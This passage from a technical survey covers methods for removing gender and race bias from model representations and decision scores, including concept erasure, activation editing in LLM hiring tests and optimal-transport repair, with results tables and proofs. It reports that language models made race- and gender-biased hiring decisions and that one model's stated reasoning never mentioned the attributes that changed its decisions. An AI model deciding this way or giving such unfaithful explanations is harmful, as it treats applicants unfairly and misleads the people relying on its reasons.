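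Abdullaev and colleagues asked 44 people to compare CHaRS with Linear-AcT on images from FLUX.1, another generator. Participants preferred CHaRS for style 54% of the time on cyberpunk images and 79% on sketches. They also preferred it for faithfulness to the original caption, 60% and 63% of the time respectively. For cyberpunk, CHaRS had its strongest effect at λ = 0.8, so even a transport-based method does not always work best at full strength.

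## Which edit reduces bias in decisions made from text?

When researchers trained classifiers to recognise professions from edited representations of biographies, matching covariances as well as means cut the gap between men and women by 40% or more for three language models. Editing the means alone did much less for two of the three. In a similar test on dialect, matching covariances brought no extra benefit. In more recent studies, large language models made hiring or admissions decisions themselves, and simple edits removed most of the measured bias in some models but failed in others.

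### The Bias in Bios test

Bias in Bios is a collection of short biographies from the web, each labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender taken from the pronouns in the text. The training portion contains 257,478 biographies, according to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). One gender dominates several of the professions, so a classifier that predicts profession can use gender as a shortcut. If most nurses are women, for example, signs that a person is a woman make "nurse" a better guess.

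The usual measure of this bias is the TPR gap, which for a profession y is

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y=P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{woman})-P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{man})$$

where Y is the true profession and Ŷ the predicted one. If a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.2. The root-mean-square (RMS) gap combines the professions:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_y \mathrm{Gap}_y^2}$$

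Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling and gives large gaps more weight. Researchers also report accuracy, because a classifier that calls everyone a professor has a gap of zero in every profession.

### Why LEACE has two results

*LEACE* reports that erasing gender from BERT's representations of the biographies reduced a logistic regression classifier's RMS gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the edited representations, the RMS gap rose to 0.158.

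The paper doesn't make clear which classifier produced the 0.084 figure. It first describes a classifier fitted to the edited representations, but then gives separate results for refitting, so the figure almost certainly comes from the classifier trained on the original representations.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, repeated the comparison with a BERT model that they had fine-tuned to predict professions. They also tested SAL, which equalises the means with a larger edit:

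| Study | Edit | Classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LEACE* | None | Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| *LEACE* | LEACE | Original | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| *LEACE* | LEACE | Refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |
| Holstege and colleagues | None | Original | 81.3% | 0.142 |
| Holstege and colleagues | LEACE | Original | 81.1% | 0.121 |
| Holstege and colleagues | SAL | Original | 78.4% | 0.133 |
| Holstege and colleagues | None | Refitted | 81.6% | 0.142 |
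| Holstege and colleagues | LEACE | Refitted | 81.6% | 0.131 |
| Holstege and colleagues | SAL | Refitted | 81.5% | 0.129 |

LEACE again worked better with the original classifier, but the reduction was only 15%, compared with 58% in the first study. The larger reduction may therefore depend on the first study's model and classifier.

Refitting the classifier after the edit can bring bias back. The original weights were fitted to unedited data, so the classifier loses the gender signal it used and can't adapt to use any gender information that remains. Refitting trains it again on data in which gender and profession are correlated, so it can learn to use that remaining information.

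Linear guardedness does not prevent this. It makes any linear score have the same average among all men as among all women, but the TPR gap is measured between men and women within a profession. The gap also depends on how many people score above the classifier's threshold, not on the average score. Suppose male and female surgeons both have an average "surgeon" score of 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the classifier labels anyone who scores above 1 a surgeon. If the scores are Gaussian, it correctly labels 31% of the male surgeons and 16% of the female surgeons.

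Refitting the classifier also removes LEACE's advantage over cruder edits. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers refitted without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited representations, so the classifier can adjust its weights to compensate. LEACE and SAL delete the same directions, so LEACE's smaller edit matters mainly when the classifier stays fixed. In the table, SAL lowers the original classifier's accuracy by three points but barely lowers the refitted classifier's.

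### What covariance matching adds

Singh and colleagues compared LEACE with a mean shift and with mean-and-covariance matching. The last two moved the representations of men's biographies towards those of women's. Preliminary experiments suggested that the choice of direction made little difference. After each edit, Singh and colleagues trained a new logistic regression classifier to predict professions:

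| Edit | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama2-7b gap | Llama2-7b accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Mean shift | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

The classifiers were new, so the LEACE figure of 0.137 for BERT corresponds to the earlier study's 0.158 after refitting, not to 0.084. Comparing 0.084 with the 0.093 for covariance matching would wrongly suggest that LEACE does better.

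On BERT and Llama2-7b, LEACE and the mean shift reduced the gap by at most 12%, while covariance matching reduced it by about 40%. On GPT-2, the edits to the means already achieved about three-quarters of the reduction. Covariance matching lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points compared with the mean shift, a modest loss given the improvement on BERT and Llama2-7b.

The surgeon example suggests why covariance matters even to a linear classifier. Once the means and covariances match, every linear score has the same average and spread among men as among women. This holds across all professions combined, but the averages and spreads can still differ within a profession, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

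The mean shift and covariance matching also require a gender for each biography. Singh and colleagues used a probe to predict it, and the probe's errors leave some men's biographies unedited and cause some women's to be edited by mistake. An employer using either method would have to infer every applicant's gender first, whereas LEACE applies the same edit to every input. Nonlinear erasers, such as the one Saillenfest and Lemberger tested on these biographies, can hide gender from stronger probes, but they lose more accuracy in predicting professions.

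### Do people of the same gender still cluster?

Matching means and covariances makes the representations of two people of the same gender no closer, on average, than those of two people of different genders. It does not guarantee that a person's nearest neighbours are unrelated to gender, and Gonen and Goldberg had found that nearest neighbours in word embeddings could still reflect gender after debiasing. Singh and colleagues therefore took 1,000 random biographies and checked how many of each one's nearest neighbours described someone of the same gender.

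After covariance matching, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours were about someone of the same gender, while the mean shift left more clustering by gender. Singh and colleagues treat 52% as the chance level because 52% of the biographies are about men. The chance level is actually about 50% (0.52² + 0.48²), because a random neighbour matches a man's gender 52% of the time and a woman's 48% of the time. The result is still close to chance. Gender no longer dominates these neighbourhoods, but a trained probe could combine weaker signals that the neighbour test misses.

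### A dialect test with no extra benefit

Singh and colleagues also predicted whether tweets were positive or negative from Llama2-7b's representations. Half of the tweets were in African-American English and half in Standard American English. By varying the share of positive tweets that were in African-American English, they controlled how strongly dialect predicted sentiment. The edits moved Standard American tweets towards African-American ones:

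| African-American share of positive tweets | Gap, no edit | Gap, mean shift | Gap, mean and covariance | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, mean shift | Accuracy, mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

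The mean shift gave the smaller gap at seven of the ten shares that Singh and colleagues tested, and its accuracy was never lower. This may be because the two dialects differed mostly in their means along the directions that matter for sentiment, but they did not test this explanation.

They say that the edits completely removed the link between the skew of the data and the classifier's bias. The table does not quite support this, because the gap was still largest at 95% with both edits. The table comes from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives lower accuracies. In both, accuracy falls sharply as the skew grows.

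### Large models that make the decision

A language model can also make a decision directly, without a separate classifier, but this can produce more bias. When *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) had Llama-3.1 name the professions in a smaller version of Bias in Bios, the RMS gap was 0.285. Four existing methods for reducing bias left it between 0.259 and 0.304.

Telling the model to be fair is the easiest remedy, but it is unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when evaluating Japanese résumés, even when prompted to ignore names and gender. Removing the name almost eliminated the bias, but this works only if nothing else in the résumé reveals the applicant's gender.

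In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in four open models. Adding a description of Meta's company culture raised the difference in Mistral Small 24B to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. The biases that emerged consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

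The models' stated reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

They then applied affine concept editing, which resets each activation's component along a direction, at every token and layer of the four open models:

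$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\left(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\right)u_d$$

Here d is race or gender. The vector u_d is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation and the result scaled to length 1. The target b_d is halfway between the two group means along u_d. The edit does not require knowing an applicant's race or gender.

This edit reduced the differences in interview rates to under one percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The directions came from synthetic scenarios but also worked on real résumés. They still worked when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network, from which the models could infer race if the college was historically Black.

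The edit uses group means but does not generally make them equal, because dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction. For example, if the mean difference is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 4, the edit leaves a difference of about (−0.18, 0.71), roughly half the original length. Linear guardedness therefore cannot explain the edit's success. More likely, the edit removes enough of what the later layers use. Those layers stay fixed, so they cannot relearn the bias as a refitted classifier can.

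Karvonen and Marks did not test covariance matching, but the edit left little bias for it to remove on this measure. The side effects varied more. The table gives the change in score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | Change in MMLU | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
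| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. The largest gap they report between groups is 15 points. Raising one group's rate to match the other's would increase the overall rate by half that gap, or 7.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient.

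A stricter test would compare the edited model's decisions with those it makes when it has no information about the applicant's race or gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used this comparison to evaluate instructions. Telling models to ignore race and gender partly reduced bias but made their answers less like those they gave without this information.

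### When the edit fails to transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had more mixed results with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They gave the models short profiles of university or job applicants, each with a name that suggested one of four races. They searched for a subspace where swapping two applicants' components would change the decision the same way swapping their names would. The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of its 2,048 dimensions.

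Replacing every applicant's component in this subspace with the average reduced Gemma's bias score by 58% for admissions and 38% for hiring. The score measures how much decisions vary by race for the same qualifications. Setting the component to zero reduced the score more for admissions, but for hiring it made Gemma reject every applicant, which brought the score to zero. Karvonen and Marks also found that setting components to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, so they used a midpoint instead.

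A subspace fitted to admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list, averaging lowered the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. In LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% for admissions but failed for hiring.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better. Their models were larger, and they removed one direction per attribute instead of hundreds of dimensions. They also edited every token and layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer, so later layers could still extract race from the name. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

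A model that makes fair decisions may still keep the information needed to make unfair ones. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or White applicant. Approval rates did not differ by race, but the difference between the groups' mean activations grew through most of the model's layers.

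Adding multiples of this difference reversed many decisions. In Gemma, moving applications with White-associated names towards the Black mean had a strong effect, while the opposite shift had little. In Qwen2.5-14B the reverse was true, so which group is moved can matter more than Singh and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested. However, the shifts were 5 to 40 times the mean difference, far more than changing a name would produce, so the reversals do not show that the unedited model discriminates.

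Further training is a more practical danger. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. As with the refitted profession classifier, a fair result before the weights changed did not guarantee one afterward.

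## What does transport add when data and scores are repaired for fairness?

Transport can give two groups the same acceptance rate at every threshold, which equalising their averages generally cannot do. It is easiest to use on scores, such as a predicted grade or a risk of default, because a score is a single number and matching by rank gives the exact transport map. Researchers also use transport on tables of features, such as income and education, before they train a classifier. This protects against any classifier trained later, but the map is much harder to estimate.

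### Why parity concerns the whole distribution

Demographic parity requires scores to have the same distribution in every protected group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have Gaussian scores, with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1 in A, and mean 2 and SD 3 in B. A lender that accepts everyone who scores above 3 accepts 0.1% of group A and 36.9% of group B.

Shifting both groups to a mean of 1 changes these rates to 2.3% and 25.2%. If the lender instead accepts everyone above −1, the same shift creates a gap. Both groups had an acceptance rate of 84.1% before the shift, but afterwards the rate is 97.7% in group A and 74.8% in group B. When the SDs differ, a shift can equalise acceptance rates at only one threshold.

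A common measure of such gaps is disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate divided by the favoured group's. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates an 80% rule, under which a ratio of 0.8 or less is a warning sign. A low ratio is not automatically illegal, because an employer can argue that the business needs the selection criterion. In the example, the ratio at a threshold of 3 is still only 0.09 after the shift.

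### Repairing one feature at a time

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed changing the data instead of the classifier, and called this repair. For each numerical feature, they rank each person among the members of their group. They then replace the person's value with the median of all the groups' values at that rank, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

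In an example with invented test scores, women have a mean of 550 and an SD of 100, and men have a mean of 400 and an SD of 50. After repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and an SD of 75, and everyone keeps their rank within their own group. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two SDs above their group's mean, so both receive 625.

Feldman and colleagues found that full repair reduced a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, much more on one dataset than on another. In census data on about 49,000 people, where the task was to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000 and the protected attribute was gender, balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72%. In German credit records for 1,000 people, where the protected attribute was age, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

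Repairing for several attributes at once can reduce accuracy by less than the sum of the reductions from separate repairs. In the census data, repairing for every combination of gender and race reduced accuracy about as much as whichever of the two separate repairs reduced it more. Feldman and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, which left enough people in each subgroup.

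The proof that the repaired groups are indistinguishable covers only the case of a single feature. Repairing several features separately leaves group differences in the correlations between features, a weakness it shares with Linear-AcT. Suppose two repaired features have mean 0 and SD 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. If the features are jointly Gaussian in each group, a classifier that accepts people whose features sum to more than 2 accepts 12.4% of the first group and 2.3% of the second.

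### Moving all the features together

Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, solved this problem by moving whole feature vectors to the groups' Wasserstein barycentre. This is the preprint of the 2019 work by Gordaliza and colleagues that the first section mentioned. If π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population, and T is the transport map from group 0 to group 1, the repair of group 0 is

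$$x\mapsto \pi_0x+\pi_1T(x)$$

Group 1 moves in the opposite direction, and both groups end up with the same distribution, the barycentre. Any classifier trained on the repaired features then accepts both groups at the same rate, whatever it predicts and however complex it is.

Weighting by population share gives the smallest average squared change, but the minority changes most. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, the majority moves a tenth of the distance between them and the minority moves nine-tenths. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) uses the midpoint instead, so that both groups change by the same expected amount. With these shares, the midpoint makes the average squared change about 2.8 times as large.

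Del Barrio and colleagues also bounded the accuracy that full repair can cost. Let K limit how quickly the probability of a positive outcome changes as a person's features change. The best classifier on the repaired features then has an error rate that exceeds that of the best classifier on the original features and group labels by at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\,K\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1}\;W_2(\mu_0,\mu_1)$$

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two group distributions. The barycentre is the target that minimises this kind of bound, which is their justification for choosing it. They caution that it is only an upper bound, so another target could still give better accuracy on a particular dataset.

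When groups differ in size, as they usually do in real datasets, moving each person to the average of their destinations (barycentric projection) leaves the groups slightly different. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split each person into several weighted copies, one for each destination. This achieves exact parity on the sample but gives no rule for repairing anyone new.

*A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) applies the repair to new people without solving the transport problem again. It first extends the map from the sample to almost every possible feature vector. The resulting map jumps between a fixed set of destinations, so the second step smooths the jumps while keeping each sample point paired with its original destination.

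Both steps preserve cyclical monotonicity, the many-dimensional version of keeping points in order, which means that no group of people could lower the total squared distance by swapping destinations. The method lets a lender repair applications as they arrive, provided that new applicants come from the same population as the old ones. But because the smooth map still passes through the original pairs, it also reproduces errors caused by a small sample.

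### Partial and random repair

Full repair can reduce accuracy too much, so Feldman and colleagues also proposed partial repair, which moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its target. Even a large λ may not hide which group a value came from. Del Barrio and colleagues give an example in which one group's values are spread evenly between K and K + 1, and the other's between −K − 1 and −K. For K = 10, moving every value 95% of the way leaves the groups' centers 1.05 apart. Each group is 1 wide, so they don't overlap, and a classifier can still identify the group every time.

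A classifier can tell two groups apart even when the Wasserstein distance between them is small, as long as they take different values, however close those values are. How well it can do so depends on the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in any one set of values. The best classifier's average error rate over the two groups is (1 − TV)/2.

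Del Barrio and colleagues proposed random repair. With probability λ, a person's features move all the way to the barycentre; otherwise they stay unchanged. The total variation distance between the two groups' repaired distributions is then at most 1 − λ. At λ = 0.95, the best classifier for identifying the group has an average error rate of at least 47.5%.

A small total variation distance (TV) between the groups' distributions also limits disparate impact, but the guarantee is weaker for selective decisions. If the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate is a, the ratio of that rate to the other group's is at least a/(a + TV). With a TV of 0.05, the ratio is at least 0.8 when a is 20%, but the guarantee falls to 0.5 when a is 5%.

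Random repair also has a practical problem. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), which uses a different randomised method, warns that such methods may not suit loans, because an applicant could reapply until the result changed. A lender could prevent this by storing each applicant's first random draw, but two identical applicants from the same group could still get different decisions.

### The price of parity for a score

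For a single score, there is an exact formula for the accuracy that parity costs. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues both proved it in 2020, as Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025) recount in *EquiPy*. Let f* be the most accurate score under squared error, which is the average outcome among people with the same features and group. Let νₛ be the distribution of f* in group s, and pₛ the group's share of the population. The smallest increase in mean squared error that achieves demographic parity is

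$$\min_{\nu}\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)$$

This is the weighted sum of squared distances from the groups' optimal scores to their barycentre. The proof is short:

1. Replacing f* with another score f increases the mean squared error by the average of (f − f*)², because f* is already the average outcome for each kind of person.
2. If f satisfies parity, it has one distribution ν in every group. Within group s, pairing each person's f* with their f is then a plan for transporting νₛ onto ν, so its average squared change is at least W₂²(νₛ, ν).
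3. The weighted sum of these costs is smallest when ν is the barycentre. If the original scores are continuous, matching by rank reaches that minimum.

The optimal fair score is therefore easy to compute. It takes a person's rank within their own group and returns the weighted average of all the groups' scores at that rank.

In the lending example, the barycentre has mean 1 and SD 2. Each group's mean changes by 1 and its SD by 1, so the squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2 for both groups, and the cost of parity is 2. The table compares this with other edits, assuming that the original scores are optimal. The gap that remains is the same weighted sum of squared distances, calculated after the edit:

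| Edit | Added squared error | Gap that remains | A and B accepted above 3 | A and B accepted above −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.1%, 36.9% | 84.1%, 84.1% |
| Shift both means to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3%, 25.2% | 97.7%, 74.8% |
| Move 71% of the way to the barycentre | 1 | 0.17 | 9.0%, 22.8% | 84.1%, 84.1% |
| Move all the way to the barycentre | 2 | 0 | 15.9%, 15.9% | 84.1%, 84.1% |
| Move A onto B | 4 | 0 | 36.9%, 36.9% | 84.1%, 84.1% |

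Half of the squared error added by full parity comes from matching the means, and half from matching the SDs. Shifting only the means therefore adds half as much error, an increase of 1. Moving part of the way to the barycentre also adds 1, but it leaves about a sixth of the gap that the shift leaves.

Partial repair is therefore a better choice for scores than the example with two separate groups might suggest. Moving scores a fraction t of the way to full repair causes t² of the full accuracy loss and leaves (1 − t)² of the gap. Moving them halfway causes a quarter of the loss and removes three-quarters of the gap. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study a version of parity that compares people of equal ability. They prove that, under this version, no other score with the same remaining gap is more accurate than the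 partially repaired one.

However, the gap on this measure can be small even when the lender fails the 80% rule. At the halfway point in the example, a lender with a threshold of 3 accepts 4.8% of group A and 27.4% of group B.

Transport matters when several people will use the score with different thresholds, or when the score itself determines something, such as an interest rate. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) uses barycentres to repair scores for use at any threshold. A lender that will use only one threshold doesn't need transport. It could accept people in group A who score above 1 and people in group B who score above 5, which selects the same 15.9% of each group as the barycentre does.

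### Adding repair to an existing model

The formula describes perfect scores, but real models have to learn them from data. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, asks whether it is enough to train an ordinary model and then transport its scores, or whether parity requires a different kind of training. Under certain assumptions, the error of the best fair method is at most a constant times the sum of two terms: the error of the best ordinary method, and the error of estimating the transport maps, which is about

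$$\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)^{-\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Here n is the amount of data, adjusted for group size. The number α measures how quickly simple maps can approximate the true ones, and β measures how quickly the set of candidate maps grows.

For example, if α = 2 and β = 1, the squared error of the maps falls at roughly the rate n^(−2/3). If the best ordinary method's squared error falls only as n^(−1/2), the total error falls at that slower rate, so transporting the scores afterwards is as good as any fair method, up to a constant factor. One of Fukuchi's assumptions is that the maps never stretch or squeeze scores by more than a fixed factor. The lending example meets this condition because its maps have slopes of 2 and 2/3.

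*EquiPy* is a software package for this kind of repair. It needs only a model's scores and the group labels, not the true outcomes or access to the model. If there are several protected attributes, it corrects the scores for each one in turn.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues measure total unfairness by adding up the unfairness for each attribute, which can miss bias against a combination of attributes. Suppose there are equal numbers of white women, white men, Black women and Black men. White women and Black men always score 1, and the other two groups always score 0. Half of each gender and half of each race then score 1, so the measured unfairness is zero.

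### Results on tabular data

*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* introduces BaryFM, a neural network that learns the velocity at which each group's points should move to reach the barycentre. The paper compares it with other barycentre methods on four datasets, training a logistic regression classifier on the repaired features each time. DWB, one of the other methods, computes the barycentre directly from the sample:

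| Data and task | Accuracy: no repair | Accuracy: DWB | Accuracy: BaryFM | Disparate impact: no repair | Disparate impact: DWB | Disparate impact: BaryFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 80.8% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| COMPAS: no reoffending within two years | 69.2% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Credit: no default | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
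| NLSY: income at or above the median | 83.7% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Both methods brought disparate impact close to 1, and BaryFM lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Stopping its flow early gives a partial repair, which usually changed both accuracy and disparate impact less.

The averages can mask differences between runs and between groups. On Adult, BaryFM's disparate impact had a spread of ±0.168 between runs, so a single repair could easily miss the 80% rule or favour women over men. For NLSY, which has four groups, the figure is the average of three groups' ratios to the favoured one, so ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 would also give 1.

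Disparate impact describes the accept-or-reject decisions of one classifier, so it doesn't show whether the groups match at other thresholds. Matching groups across thresholds is the main advantage of transport over a mean shift. The comparison also includes no edit that only equalises the means, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required matching whole distributions.

### Objections

Transport can edit a person's features or score only if their group is known. Collecting this information may infringe privacy, as *Repairing without Retraining* acknowledges, and using it may be illegal. US law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which is making choices explicitly because of someone's membership of a protected group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a fire department's promotion test had a disparate impact, and the Supreme Court found that discarding the results was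 disparate treatment of the majority. Feldman and colleagues note that any repair has to address this circularity, in which correcting disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment.

A model can infer the group from other features, so leaving out the group label doesn't solve the problem. A decision-maker could instead rank people within some other category, as Texas did when it admitted the top tenth of every high school's students to the University of Texas. The school a student attends correlates with race, but ranking within schools guarantees parity only between schools.

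People may also object that repair treats equal scores differently. In the lending example, a score of 2 becomes 5 in group A but 1 in group B. Defenders can reply that repair keeps everyone's rank within their group and makes the smallest average squared change that achieves parity. This is a good answer if the original scores are biased and a 2 in group A represents a stronger applicant than a 2 in group B. But if scores mean the same thing in both groups, repair treats equally qualified people unequally.

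Accuracy figures can't show which of these is true, because they usually come from the same records as the scores. Feldman and colleagues point out that lower accuracy may even be desirable if the original accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination.

Overall parity may be the wrong goal. Generali Lince and colleagues argue that equal distributions overall can hide unfairness between people of similar ability. They require parity at each level of ability, so they match by rank only among people in the same ability range. Under their causal assumptions, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's group while holding their ability fixed would not change the distribution of their predictions.

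They tested this on records of over 21,000 US law students, predicting first-year grades for Black and white students. Nobody can observe ability directly, so they estimated it in two ways, with a causal model and with an autoencoder. The table gives each result as a multiple of the value for the unedited model:

| Ability estimate | Method | Prediction error | Gap at equal ability | Overall gap |
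|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Parity at each ability level | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder | Predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | Parity at each ability level | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

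With the causal model, overall parity and parity at each ability level hardly conflicted. Enforcing either one raised the prediction error by about 5% and removed over 90% of both the overall gap and the gap at equal ability. With the autoencoder, enforcing overall parity made the gap at equal ability almost 17 times as large, and enforcing parity at each ability level left 77% of the overall gap.

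The autoencoder's estimate of ability must differ by race, because predicting from it alone left 69% of the overall gap. This violates the method's assumption that ability is independent of race. Transport can enforce parity either overall or at each ability level, but someone has to choose between them first. Parity at each ability level preserves any effects of unequal schooling in the estimate, while overall parity removes information about any real differences in preparation that the decision should take into account.

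## What is lost when the concept is correlated with the task?

When a concept is correlated with the task, both kinds of edit harm task performance. If positive task labels are more common in one group, that difference helps separate the groups, so an edit that removes all differences between the groups removes that one too.

The earlier example with the values 0 and 2 shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose the value only records the task label, 0 for no and 2 for yes. In group A, 10% of the members have the value 2, and in group B, 90% do. Three edits go wrong in different ways:

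- LEACE sends every input to the overall mean, which destroys the task label.
- A mean shift keeps the label readable, but it also lets a nonlinear probe identify the group every time.
- Optimal transport from A to B gives 80% of group A the wrong label.

### The base-rate bound

The share of a group whose true label is yes is the group's base rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that different base rates force any classifier that satisfies demographic parity to make errors. Let the base rates be p_A and p_B, and suppose the classifier says yes to the same share r of each group. Then

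$$\mathrm{err}_A+\mathrm{err}_B\;\ge\;|p_A-r|+|r-p_B|\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|$$

The first step holds because a classifier that labels a share r of a group positive, when the correct share is p, must misclassify at least |p − r| of the group. The second step follows from the triangle inequality.

If an edit makes the two group distributions identical, every classifier that uses only the edited representation satisfies parity, so the bound applies to all of them. In the example, the base rates are 0.1 and 0.9, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.8. Transport reaches this minimum, with 0.8 in group A and 0 in group B.

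The bound requires at least one group's error rate to be half the gap in base rates or more, but it does not determine which group's. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and a classifier ranks everyone correctly within their group. If it predicts positive for the same share r of each group, the two error rates add up to the minimum of 30 percentage points at any r between 20% and 50%. If the first group is 90% of the population, r = 50% gives an overall error rate of 3%, but the minority's error rate is 30%. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide this difference.

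A similar bound applies to LEACE and other edits that only equalise means. After such an edit, a linear score has the same average m in both groups. Its mean absolute error in a group with base rate p is at least |p − m|, so the two groups' errors again add up to at least the gap in base rates. This bound may not hold for yes-or-no decisions made by thresholding the score, because equal average scores do not guarantee equal acceptance rates.

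Approximate parity lowers the minimum. If the acceptance rates differ by δ, the error rates must add up to at least |p_A − p_B| − δ. Zhao and Gordon studied this trade-off on the census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained a neural network to predict income while a second network tried to identify gender from its last hidden layer, and varied how strongly training rewarded the first network for defeating the second:

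| Weight on hiding gender | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Zhao and Gordon say that the results agree with their theory, but the bound did not require this rise in errors. Even for exact parity, it only requires the errors to sum to at least 0.197, and the ordinary network's errors already exceeded that. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 removed most of the remaining difference in acceptance rates and added few errors, but raising it from 5 to 50 added many errors and hardly improved parity. This suggests a weakness in the training method.

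*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) identifies exactly which combinations of accuracy and invariance a representation can reach in regression, and some of those it can reach in classification.

Other fairness requirements avoid the conflict. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that requiring equal error rates in both groups still allows a perfect classifier, even if the base rates differ. So does requiring the groups to match only among people with the same task label.

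### What the task label reveals by itself

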